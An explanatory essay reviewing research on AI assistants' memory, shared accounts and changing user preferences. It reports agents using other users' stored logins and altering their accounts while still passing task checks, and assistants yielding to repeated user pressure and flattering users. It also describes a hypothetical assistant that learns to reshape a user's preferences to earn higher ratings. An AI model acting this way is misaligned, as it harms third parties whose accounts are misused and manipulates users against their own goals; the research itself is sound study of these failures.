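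Recommender designers have used this equivalence. A context-aware recommender considers the user, the item and the circumstances, such as the time, the place or who else is there. *Interpreting Contextual Effects By Contextual Modeling In Recommender Systems* (2017) gives the example of someone who chooses one film to watch with children and another to watch with a partner. *A multidimensional approach for context-aware recommendation in mobile commerce* (2009) replaces such a person with several "new users", one for each group of similar situations. This is the same operation as splitting a shared account, but applied to a single person.

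The problem is not always this bad, because real moods and housemates rarely follow identical schedules. White and colleagues' classifier could usually identify a shared computer, even though people who used a computer alone presumably had changing moods too. But its classifications were based on which explanation was more common for a given pattern, so it would tend to misclassify people with unusual routines.

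### What could tell them apart

Conversations contain many facts about users that don't change with mood, and these would be better evidence than choices for telling whether an account is shared. If an account's user says on Monday that they were born in 1984 and on Wednesday that they are in fourth grade, two people are probably using it. But one person may also seem to contradict themselves because they are writing a story, asking on a relative's behalf or holding two jobs. A lack of contradictions doesn't show that an account has only one user, because many users never mention their age or job.

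Overlapping use is another clue to whether an account has more than one user. One person can have a phone and a laptop open together, but can't type in Leeds and Lisbon at the same time. Where people talk to the device, voice can also link two requests to the same speaker. For moods, the useful evidence is the reason a person gives, such as a remark about a dreadful day just before an unusual request.

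Unlike a film recommender, an assistant that remembers facts needs this evidence. Suppose an account shows careful home cooking during the week and late-night takeaways at weekends, and a note from a weekday chat records a peanut allergy. If Priya made both kinds of request, the allergy applies to the takeaways too, and an assistant that splits her into two users might suggest a dish containing peanuts. If her housemate orders the takeaways, applying the allergy to them would needlessly restrict the housemate's meals and reveal something about Priya's health. Wrongly splitting one person into two is the more dangerous mistake for an allergy, but wrongly merging two people could easily be worse for a note about antidepressants or a pregnancy.

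### A bad evening in the memory store

Suppose a woman who has just argued with a friend asks an assistant how to spend the weekend. It suggests calling some friends, and she replies, "Stop suggesting I see friends." The assistant saves this as a preference. Three weeks later, she has made up with the friend and asks for ideas for a free Saturday. The assistant suggests a museum, a long run and a recipe. These are reasonable ideas, and nothing in the list shows that the saved preference ruled out seeing friends, so she has no reason to correct it. If she follows the advice, her history will include more weekends alone, which will make the saved preference look more accurate.

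She might have written the sentence because she was upset for one evening, or because she had moved to a town where she knows nobody. She might have meant friends from work, or her teenage son might have typed it. The note fits all of these possibilities because it leaves out the date, the argument and who wrote it. Asking her that night whether to remember it permanently might not have helped, since an angry person is likely to overestimate how long they will want to be left alone.

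Audits of real memories can't show how often this happens. Dash and colleagues found that emotions and perceptions, which they regard as passing, made up only about 20% of the psychological content in ChatGPT's notes. Most of the rest was desires, intentions and other things they regard as more durable. But a note about avoiding friends would count as a desire, however briefly the woman felt it. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* gives a milder example, in which the reporter once asked for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils and ChatGPT has since remembered a dislike of lentils.

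Some designers have started to treat moods separately. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) describes a memory system that deliberately has no category for passing emotions. It files frustration about a deadline under obligations, and the emotion makes that category more prominent only briefly. *MemBubble* (2026), a test of how memory affects the variety of a model's answers, uses a prompt that separates clear and stable preferences from temporary emotions or physical states. Both approaches would treat "I'm frustrated right now" as temporary. The remark about friends is harder to classify, because it is worded as an instruction and mentions no feeling.

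Models may also not adjust their replies to a user's mood. Harry and colleagues put value-laden questions to three language models on behalf of six psychological types of user, and the answers barely differed between a panicking user and a confident one. They also tested reward models, the scoring functions that companies use in training, whose scores did change with the user's state, but in opposite directions. One reward model scored replies to a vulnerable user highest of all, and another scored them lowest. An assistant could therefore reply without adjusting for a bad mood and still save a preference that the mood produced.

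Researchers have tested outdated preferences more thoroughly than passing ones. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (*HorizonBench*, 2026) generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users. In one case, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct advice, but mentions only the new job. The model must then choose among five replies, and for most changed preferences one of them suits the old preference. When the 25 models in the main test answered wrongly, they picked the outdated reply 29% of the time, compared with 25% if their errors had been spread evenly across the four wrong replies. They were also 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Both gaps are small, but they appeared in every model.

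The best of the 25 models scored 52.8% on questions that the researchers had selected for difficulty. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, scored 27% and 58% on a set of 200 questions when given only the relevant conversations. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change in preference raised those scores by 22 and 11 points. The models could use a new preference when the user stated it, but often failed to infer it from events.

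An assistant can also infer too much, and one that rewrote a user's profile after every piece of news would usually be wrong. To make their simulation realistic, Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks about everyday preferences and planned experiences. Only 17.5% of the experiences were followed by large shifts in several of the preferences that people had linked to them, and mood on the day of the survey may explain some of those shifts.

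An assistant can also apply preferences from one part of a person's life to another. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested four memory systems with four language models. It found that keeping notes in files helped the models select the right preference, but also led them to apply preferences in settings where they didn't belong.

Willison, the programmer whose dog picture came back with a Half Moon Bay sign, complained in 2025 that a fondness for dogs in pelican costumes could affect serious work. "I try a lot of stupid things with these models," Willison wrote. Willison also had to restart a test of how well a model could guess where a photograph was taken, after realizing that the model could have taken the town from earlier chats.

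The playful chats seem to have done less harm than Willison feared. ChatGPT's summary listed requests for a dramatic pelican and a Russian-accented walrus, but it also included a note that the user always expected practical content underneath. Willison admitted that the summary showed "quite good taste". One person was using the same account for work and play, so identifying the user correctly would have changed nothing. Willison asked for memory that stays inside a project, and OpenAI released that option in August 2025. It helps people keep their roles separate, because they know in advance when they are starting work, but few people would open a separate project before a bad evening.

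## Which of a person's changing preferences should an assistant learn?

Many of the Amsterdam employees who ordered fruit took junk food when the snacks arrived. An assistant that identified each of them correctly would still have to decide whether to learn from the order or the later choice. It could follow what people choose in the moment, what they tell it to do, or what they would endorse on reflection. It could also keep a separate preference for each situation.

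### Choices in the moment

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, inferred from what people do, from stated preferences, which are what people say they want. Recommenders mostly learn revealed preferences from signs of engagement such as clicks and viewing time. Assistants can learn them from ratings or the length of a conversation. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these signals may reflect immediate satisfaction and conflict with a user's long-term goals. For example, a student who always asks for finished answers seems to want them, though hints would teach the student more.

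*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly all the crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl. The paper's model divides a user into an impulsive self and a deliberate self, who look through a stream of items such as videos.

Each item appeals to the impulsive self with probability *p*, in which case the user goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise, the deliberate self decides whether to stay. The deliberate self gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough, which happens with probability 1 − *q* after each one. It gets nothing from the rest. With every item, the user also gives up *W*, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

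A visit therefore has two parts. The deliberate self enjoys 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W. Adding the two parts gives

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, and the platform gradually makes its videos harder to stop watching.

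| Chance that the impulsive self continues (p) | Average items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that measured only the length of visits would count every change up to p = 0.8 as an improvement. At 0.9, a visit would last 14 items and leave the user worse off by 4. The deliberate self foresees this and doesn't visit at all. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

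Longer visits can also be a good sign. If p stays at 0 and better videos raise q to 0.89, the average visit also lasts about nine items, but the user's welfare is about 9 instead of 1. A little temptation can help too, if the more tempting videos are more valuable. With v = 2 + p, welfare rises to about 6.5 at p = 0.55 and then falls. A platform that looks only at the length of visits can't tell these cases apart, so it could make its users worse off even if it cared only about their happiness.

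The model describes feeds, but chatbot ratings show a similar conflict. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average. Some people later regretted sending personal messages that Claude had drafted, and said things like "it wasn't me". An assistant that learned only from the ratings would miss this regret. Sharma and colleagues add that the high ratings might reflect a real wish to let someone else decide.

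Users seem to want only so much flattery, however. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) took an ordinary chatbot that was already rather sycophantic and made it more so. Users found the altered version less useful and less enjoyable. Following people's choices might therefore produce an assistant that agrees too readily, but probably not one that becomes ever more flattering.

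### What people say they want

An alternative is to ask people directly. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested how well Twitter's engagement-based feed matched its users' stated preferences (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). They recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

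Engagement was a tolerable guide to what people said they wanted in general, but a poor one for politics. Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets to those in the chronological feed (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political tweets less (by 0.18). The algorithm also chose angrier tweets (by 0.47) and more tweets hostile to the other political side (by 0.24).

The researchers then simulated a feed based on stated preferences by picking the ten tweets that each person had rated highest. This feed was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, but when the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed had much less of it without showing people more from their own side. The researchers had only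 about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected by the engagement algorithm, so a real feed might turn out differently. People also answered yes or no just after reading each tweet, without much reflection.

People can give an assistant more considered instructions, but these can conflict too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant always obeys the latest instruction, her first one was pointless, because it was meant to overrule later ones. If it always obeys the first, she can't reverse it even if she has recovered.

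Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested how a language model responds when a user's immediate preference conflicts with a long-term goal. They used GPT-4o to write 250 scenarios containing such a conflict. One copy of Qwen3, an open-weight model, played the assistant and defended the goal, while another played the user and argued for the preference over ten rounds.

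The assistant increasingly sided with the immediate preference as the rounds went on. Describing the user's personality and background made no significant difference, but the assistant gave in more often when the simulated user argued from personal experience. A real person's experience can be a good reason to change a plan, so giving in isn't always a mistake, though it is harder to defend when the reason is that someone has asked ten times.

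### A preference for each situation

An assistant can avoid some of these conflicts by keeping a separate preference for each situation. It could record that someone wants blunt criticism on most days and encouragement after a rejection, but it would then have to judge when each preference applies. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) tests this judgment by having models choose whether to ignore a remembered preference, let it support the task or let it dominate. A love of jazz, for example, should probably have no effect on a letter to the landlord, some effect on party plans and a large effect on the choice of an album.

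Recording each preference with the mood or situation it belongs to works well when the person would accept both preferences whatever mood they were in. Someone who likes slow music at bedtime and fast music at the gym doesn't object to their bedtime music while they're at the gym. But suppose a man wants help writing cruel messages to his former partner whenever he is angry, and is ashamed of them the next morning. A note that he wants such help when he is angry would be accurate, but it wouldn't tell the assistant whether to provide it.

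Learning a separate preference for each situation leaves less data for each one, as splitting an account does. The assistant also has to recognize the situation, often from a few typed words.

### Looking for the deliberate preference

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to infer deliberate preferences from whether people come back. They assume that a useful session makes someone more likely to return for a long time, while the pull of a merely tempting one soon fades. Their formula for how often a user returns at time t is

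λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′))]

where μ is the user's basic rate of return and the sum covers every earlier session, each at its own time t′. For each session, α₁ measures how well the content suited the user's impulsive tastes, and α₂ how well it suited their deliberate ones. The β values control how quickly each effect fades. In most of the experiments β₁ was 4 and β₂ was 1, so after one unit of time the impulsive effect had fallen to 2% of its original strength and the deliberate effect to 37%.

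Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, enough data on return visits will reveal both sets of tastes. In simulations, recommendations based on the estimated deliberate tastes gave users the highest possible utility. Recommendations based on both sets of tastes, which stood in for engagement, gave them roughly half that utility, even when the two sets conflicted only slightly.

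These results don't show that the method would work on real people, because the simulated users followed the formula exactly. The method failed when both effects faded at the same rate, and it doesn't cover long-term addiction, in which people keep returning to something that does them no good. It may also need an unrealistic amount of data. One experiment used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each from a single simulated user, which would take a real person about 280 years at ten sessions a day.

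Return visits are also a weaker clue for assistants than for feeds. Someone whose assistant completes their tax return in one session may have no reason to come back for weeks. On a shared account, a useful session might seem to have brought one person back when in fact someone else logged in.

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) takes a more direct approach, using a language model to help people work out their preferences through a guided conversation. It draws on consumer research in which people gave more stable answers after considering trade-offs. But such a conversation can also shape the answers. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that asking about a preference is itself an intervention. They cite the classic finding that people view a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die.

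### When the assistant changes the preference

If an assistant can change what people want, it can earn approval without giving them what they originally wanted. Carroll and colleagues imagine that developers train Alice's assistant to maximize her future satisfaction. During training, it learns that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up content with fast food and gives the assistant the highest rating, though this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

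Their example of Bob shows how ordinary training can reward this. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so he rates the first one the system shows him −100. But it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one 100. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. From the third step on, a system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them does better by converting him.

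Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to choose the preferences that an assistant should serve.

| Preferences that the assistant should serve | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to satisfy |
| Their final preferences | Ignores earlier objections to how the assistant changed them |
| Their initial preferences | Can stop them from changing their mind |
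| The preferences they would have developed without the assistant | Doesn't help them develop better ones, and can still lead to bad influence |
| Their preferences at each moment, with no influence on how these develop | May allow the assistant to do almost nothing |
| Their immediate preferences, ignoring all later effects | Still rewards quick influence, such as clickbait |
| One set of preferences chosen as the correct one | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
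| Every version of the person's preferences, by doing only what all of them rate at least as highly as doing nothing | Often rules out everything except doing nothing |

All eight either allowed harmful influence in some example or were too cautious to be practical. The examples are very simple, but they assume the system knows all of a person's possible preferences and how they change. A real assistant would have the same problem with much less information.

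It is less clear how much today's assistants change people's preferences. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. People were less willing to repair the relationship if the chatbot was sycophantic than if it wasn't. If an assistant sided with the woman who had argued with her friend, it might therefore help prolong her wish to be left alone.

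Conlon and Schwardmann found a more reassuring result when they compared AI advice with no advice. Their 1,500 participants said which way they were leaning, then made decisions about matters like investing and sharing money. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, but its advice still brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed had expected the advice to drive them apart. However, these were single decisions, so the experiment can't show the effect of months of conversation with an assistant that remembers the user.

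### Is it paternalistic to favour reflection?

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the deliberate self's preferences are the person's real ones. An assistant that acted on this assumption could easily become paternalistic. It would usually have to guess what someone would endorse on reflection, and the guess might be based more on its developers' idea of a good life than on the user's. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI that substitutes its own value judgments for the user's may disempower them, even if the intent is good. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI may resist what someone wants now for their long-term flourishing, and whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions should define flourishing.

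The reflective self is not always right either. Because of the hot–cold empathy gap, a plan made on a good day may be too strict for a bad one. Some people who ordered fruit and later took chocolate may simply have enjoyed the chocolate.

One reply is that an assistant can't avoid influencing people. A host affects how much the guests eat by refilling the bowl as well as by moving it. Kanwal and Tran make this point about any system that structures how people interact. It is a good reason to doubt that following clicks is neutral, but it doesn't show that reflection is the better guide.

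Kanwal and Tran also note that schools and public health services deliberately shape some preferences, such as those about tolerance or smoking. That comparison seems weaker because voters have some control over public institutions but very little over a company's chatbot.

A better defence is that the standard can be the user's own. If Alice has asked for help with her diet, an assistant that reminds her of it applies her standard rather than its developers'. This defence is strong when the person has stated the goal, but much weaker when software has inferred it from their behaviour.

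The assistant can also disagree without overriding the user. Kelley and Riedl compared nine models' answers to 250 personal questions, with and without a description of the user. On average, the personalized answer was more emotionally supportive in 66% of comparisons, but more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27%. The users were invented and a language model judged the answers, but the result suggests that an assistant can be kind to someone and still question what they say.

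Acting on a request and learning from it are also separate decisions. When Alice asks for a burger, the assistant can remind her of her rule and order the burger if she still wants it. She originally asked it to refuse, but this leaves the decision with her. The assistant can place the order without deleting the rule or recording that she likes fast food. If she orders burgers every week, it can ask whether she still wants the rule, preferably when she isn't hungry.

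## Where do AI assistants with memory attribute preferences to the wrong person?

When an account's notes describe several people, an assistant can apply one person's clear and lasting preference to another. Several experiments published in 2026 tested for this error, but most used assistants that pool the memories of separate, known users, rather than assistants shared by a family on one login.

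### Four places for a mistake

Suppose Tom tells his assistant, "My wife is vegetarian. Where should we eat on Saturday?" The assistant hears the remark, saves a note about it, retrieves the note in a later chat and acts on it. It can mix people up at any of these four stages.

At the first stage, the software has to identify who is speaking. In a typed chat, it usually treats the account holder as the speaker. If Tom's teenage daughter borrows his laptop and types "I'm vegetarian", the software attributes the remark to Tom. It may make the same mistake with pasted text, such as when Tom pastes in a friend's email that says "I can't eat gluten" and asks for help with a reply. A smart speaker in the kitchen can also use the sound of the voice to identify the person.

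The model then condenses Tom's remark about his wife's diet into a note. A good note would be "User's wife is vegetarian". "User is vegetarian" attributes her diet to Tom, and "User prefers vegetarian restaurants" makes much the same mistake less obviously. A remark has both a speaker and a subject, here Tom and his wife, and a short note can easily lose one of them. On a shared account, even the good note can mislead. If Tom's wife logs in next, the note will seem to mean that she has a vegetarian wife.

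Condensing a remark into a note can also make it more definite. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called PASB in which saved notes sometimes stated a claim more confidently than the user had. Similarly, an assistant could save "my wife is trying to eat less meat" as "vegetarian".

Assistants retrieve notes mostly by topic. When Tom asks for a steakhouse for his brother's birthday, the note about his wife's diet matches the search, although she won't be there. If Tom knows two people with the same name, the search may also return notes about the wrong one.

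Finally, the model uses or ignores each note in its prompt. It might ignore the note about Tom's wife, or follow it and book a vegetarian restaurant for the two brothers. A good model can therefore make up for a mistake in retrieval. Mistakes can also start at this step, when a poor model misuses a note that names the right person.

An error can also feed back into memory. Lin and colleagues describe simulations by Kaneko and colleagues in which assistants repeated or assumed personal details about a user, prompting replies that reinforced the stored profile. If the assistant suggests a vegetarian café "since you don't eat meat", and Tom only answers that the café sounds fine, the assistant now has a second piece of evidence for a diet he doesn't follow.

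### Two people called Alex

Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, examined the retrieval stage on its own by reading the text that the memory system put in the prompt, before any model wrote an answer. In their main example, a user is writing a message about a meeting with Alex, and the memory store contains facts about two people called Alex.

The test used invented people and projects, with facts such as meeting times that changed over the month. It had 1,200 unfinished messages, and the system could add up to six facts to the prompt for each. Because some people shared a first name, 223 of the messages were ambiguous.

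A fact about the wrong person appeared in 145 of the 1,200 prompts (12.1%), all of them containing an ambiguous name. Such names led to this error about 65% of the time. The overall rate mostly reflects how many namesakes the researchers included, and a user who knows only one Alex would not have this problem.

Keeping only facts about the person the user is writing to removed every wrong-person fact from the main test, but this filter found the right fact only 2% of the time when a message was about somebody else. When Tom writes to a restaurant, his wife is a third party, so the filter would usually leave out her diet even when he needed it.

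Deng and Sinchaisri also tried a more flexible method, which gives each possible Alex a score:

s = R + L + 0.25 × 2^(−d/30)

R is 1 if this Alex is the person the user is writing to and 0 otherwise. L is the share of the recipient's connections in memory that lead to this Alex, and d is the number of days since this Alex last came up. The software turns each candidate's score, s, into a probability by dividing e^(2s) by the sum of e^(2s) over all candidates.

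Suppose the user is writing to Sam. Alex Chen works with Sam and accounts for half of Sam's connections, but last came up 30 days ago, so Chen's score is 0 + 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625. The user's cousin Alex Rossi came up today but has no connection to Sam, so Rossi's score is 0.25. This makes Chen 68% likely to be the right Alex, so the software keeps the facts about Chen and drops those about Rossi.

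This method reduced the share of prompts containing facts about the wrong person from 12.1% to 3.2%, and the system still found the right fact for 98.5% of messages about third parties. But the method works only if the memory store lists the two people separately.

In the second test, Deng and Sinchaisri put ten long conversations from LoCoMo, a public benchmark, into a single store that didn't distinguish between speakers with the same first name. When a question concerned a speaker who shared a first name with someone in another conversation, 54.3% of prompts contained a fact from the namesake's conversation. Filtering by conversation partner reduced this to 30.1%. The scoring method couldn't help because the store listed two different Johns as "john", so there were no separate candidates to score.

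The 54.3% figure is not an estimate for ordinary users, because nobody's real memory store consists of ten unrelated conversations. But the case of the two Johns is more like a shared account than the case of the two Alexes is. In notes like those Willison printed, every family member sharing the account would be called "User".

The system also tended to supply something even when it had nothing relevant. Deng and Sinchaisri wrote 60 requests that the stored notes could not answer. Every method without a separate rule for returning nothing supplied another person's fact of the right kind, such as a namesake's meeting time. A borrowed account could easily create this situation, since the borrower may have no notes there.

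### Somebody else's password

A wrong fact in the prompt does no harm if the model ignores it, so *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) measured how often models ignore such facts. The study used logins instead of preferences because it is easy to check whose account an agent has entered. The tests ran in AppWorld, which simulates apps such as Amazon, Gmail and Venmo and has 99 invented users.

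They distinguish three events. Exposure means that another user's login reaches the prompt. Misuse means that the agent acts in that user's account, and harm means that something in the account changes. In AppWorld, harm can't occur without misuse, or misuse without exposure, so

chance of harm = chance of exposure × chance of misuse after exposure × chance of a change after misuse

To measure exposure, the researchers put all 763 past logins into one shared store. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, another user's login was among the five notes retrieved. The figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6% across 54 versions of the store and search method. Only giving each user a separate store stopped other users' logins from being retrieved.

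However, misuse was rare. DeepSeek Flash did not use another person's login in any of 60 tasks when each note described the earlier task it came from. It used another person's login in three of 60 tasks when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30. Judging a shared memory store by exposure alone would therefore greatly exaggerate the danger.

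So and colleagues then looked for the conditions that make misuse likely. They gave each agent a memory that was accurate except for one app login, which they replaced with another person's working login. The heading described the logins as records from the user's earlier sessions and invited the agent to use them directly, and nothing named the real owner. The agent could have looked up the user's own password, but all seven models used the other person's login in 80% to 94% of runs.

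| Model | Listed as the user's record, no owner named | Note from an earlier session, no owner named | The same note with the owner named |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 31 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30 | 18 | 0 |

Exposure was certain by design in the Claude Sonnet 5 runs with the ownerless record. The agent misused the login in 31 of 35 runs (89%) and changed the other person's account in 15 of those 31 (48%), so it did harm in 43% of all runs. That figure excludes runs in which the agent only read somebody's email.

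The last two columns differ only in whether each line names an owner. The study's main result combines them with 60 earlier pairs of runs: naming the owner cut misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1. When the usernames were phone numbers, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 each misused 17 of 35 unlabelled logins and none of the labelled ones, so the models were not just comparing the owner's name with the username.

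The benefit of an owner label depends on the process that writes it, because a wrong name largely removed that benefit. When the note named the current user as the owner of somebody else's login, the two models used the login in 13 and 19 of 35 runs. When the wrong name came at the start of a record instead of inside a sentence, they used the login in 32 and 30 runs, about as often as with no label.

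The researchers describe this as a stress test that does not estimate how often misuse happens. They removed the user's own login, supplied a single wrong one and described it as the user's. When they restored the user's own login alongside the wrong one, misuse fell from 31 runs to one for DeepSeek Flash and from 31 to none for Claude Sonnet 5. Supplying three wrong logins instead of one also reduced misuse, to 10 runs for DeepSeek Flash and three for Claude Sonnet 5. The models seem to have relied on a record most when memory contained no alternative.

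### Somebody else's milk tea

Preferences may be harder to keep apart than passwords. Using a password for anyone but the account's owner is clearly a mistake, but another customer's favourite drink could be a sensible suggestion, and an assistant might reasonably mention it without assuming that the user wants it.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, tested assistants that learn from one another's users. Their own design shares only general know-how, such as the steps for booking a flight, and looks up preferences in the current user's memory. For comparison, they built a version that also retrieved other users' preferences. They reserved at least seven of its ten retrieval slots for the current user's notes when enough were available. They labelled the remaining notes as other users' and told the agent to treat them only as weak hints and, for service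 tasks such as ordering food, not to copy another user's exact preferences.

Agents sometimes copied other people's preferences. In one test, a user wanted a particular milk tea, and the user's own notes specified extra ice. The agent ordered it hot, as another customer had, and attributed the choice to the user's earlier preference. In another test, the agent booked a business-class flight to Seoul because somebody else liked business class, although the task required economy.

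Hu and colleagues examined failed tasks in which other people's preferences had been in the prompt. They confirmed that the model had misused those preferences in 235 of 6,809 failures on service tasks and 166 of 4,904 failures on programming tasks, or about 3% of each. The rate varied widely between models. On the programming tasks, it was 10.7% for Gemma 4 and 0.3% for DeepSeek v4-flash.

These are shares of failures, not of all tasks, so they don't show how often a user would get the wrong drink. Even among failures, they probably undercount misuse. A language model first picked out suspicious cases, and the researchers counted only those it then confirmed three times in a row. They didn't measure how many cases the first check missed, or look for misuse in tasks that succeeded.

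The labels were therefore less effective here than in the test with logins, but the two studies differ in too many ways to say why. Hu and colleagues' prompt explicitly allowed other people's preferences as hints, which may have encouraged the agents to use them. But on both sets of tasks, all four models scored higher on average when they could look up only the current user's preferences, although the gap was sometimes tiny.

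### Habits that become the default

A remark that doesn't look like a preference can still affect another user. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that answers questions about hospital records for several members of staff. One user asks how many patients there were last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves the exchange. A later user asks the same question but means the previous calendar year, and is told two when the right answer is zero.

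Yang and colleagues use the term "unintentional cross-user contamination" for cases where an agent wrongly applies what it learned from one user to another. They call it unintentional because the first user did nothing wrong and didn't mean to affect anyone else. The contamination can change how the agent interprets a word, how it processes data, or which steps it follows. In a simulated workplace chat, one user agreed with the agent that #general was for official announcements. When another user asked it to post a survey in the most popular channel, which was #general, the agent posted it in #random instead, halving the survey's reach.

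A parent might tell a shared assistant in the kitchen that "dinner" means a meal for four, and it might then give a partner who is home alone a shopping list for four.

The researchers wrote 34 such conventions and paired each with up to three later tasks on related subjects. The earlier conversation changed the result in 57% to 71% of runs, depending on the data. These rates are high partly because they designed each convention to cause an error if the agent reused it, and kept only tasks that the agent could otherwise do correctly. They tested only GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

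They then had a language model remove personal conventions from each conversation before saving it. In the workplace chat, this cut contamination from 57% to 6%. It helped less with the two hospital databases, where the rates fell from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41%. The agent had also saved the code it wrote for the first user, and the convention remained in that code after the model removed it from the text. Correcting the visible note may therefore not be enough for assistants that also save procedures.

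### How a right answer can hide the mistake

Most tests of memory ask a question and mark the answer, so they can miss an attribution error when the model still answers correctly. In 94 of the 145 wrong-person prompts that Deng and Sinchaisri found, the right person's fact came first and the namesake's came lower down. A model that used the first fact would answer correctly, and the test would not detect the error. With a slightly different question, the model might give the wrong meeting time from the same memory.

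Deng and Sinchaisri therefore scored each prompt separately from the answer. When the store held the fact that the user needed, they used

clean = C × (1 − O) × (1 − W)

where C is 1 if the prompt contains the current fact, O is 1 if it contains an outdated one, and W is 1 if it contains the wrong person's. A prompt with both Alexes' meeting times has C = 1 and W = 1, so its score is 0. Their system included the current fact in 99.8% of prompts, but only 87.7% were clean. A test that checked only whether the right fact was there would have missed the difference.

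Checking only whether an agent completed its task has the same weakness. In 29 runs that So and colleagues found, the agent passed AppWorld's official check even though it had used another person's account. In one, DeepSeek Flash used someone else's saved card to buy the earbuds the user had asked for, and passed all nine tests. The tests confirmed that the right earbuds had been ordered, but not that the right person had paid.

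After logging in with someone else's details, the agents also rarely looked at the account's profile. DeepSeek Flash did so in 12 of 98 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 5 of 116.

Users may not notice the error, because a wrong answer often looks like a normal one. In one of Yang and colleagues' two hospital databases, 98% of the failures caused by contamination were confident wrong answers rather than error messages. In the other, more complex database, the share was 59%, because the borrowed code failed to run more often.

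Many benchmarks can't reveal attribution errors between users because they assume that each memory store has a single user, as *GateMem* (2026) points out. *HEAMS* (2026), a set of tests for memory systems, reports that its developers knew of no benchmark that tests whether users can see what a system has stored about them or have it corrected. A family might notice a misattributed note if the service shows them what it has stored, but they also need a way to change it.

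### Known users and unknown ones

In all the experiments on shared memory, the researchers knew who had supplied each record and who was making each request. Companies can know this too when an assistant pools what it learns but every employee has a separate login, and they can then enforce ownership outside the model. Lin and colleagues describe MemLeak, a study by Mudgal and colleagues with synthetic users, in which searches of a pooled store returned other users' entries. Dividing the store by user, filtering entries by owner before retrieval, and checking each entry's owner after retrieval each prevented this.

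Designers don't always separate users' memories, because sharing memory also has benefits. *PiSAs* (2026) tested agents that serve several users and found that a partly shared memory raised the completeness of the agents' work from 58.9% to 65.5%. But violations of access limits rose from 11.0% to 36.5%, and telling the agents to respect privacy did not eliminate leaks from the shared memory.

*GateMem* includes 23 simulated households, each with about ten people who interact with the assistant. The system receives the identity of the person behind every message and question. It has to help people who are entitled to an answer, withhold private information from others and forget what someone has asked it to delete. Even with everyone identified, no method in the benchmark did all three well.

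When a family shares one chatbot login, the service has no record of which person wrote each message. Dividing memory by account, which worked in MemLeak, has no effect here because everyone's notes are already in the same account. Researchers with access to the whole memory store could count its contradictions, but they would have to ask the family which notes were wrong. This is probably why no study gives a rate of attribution errors for shared chatbot accounts.

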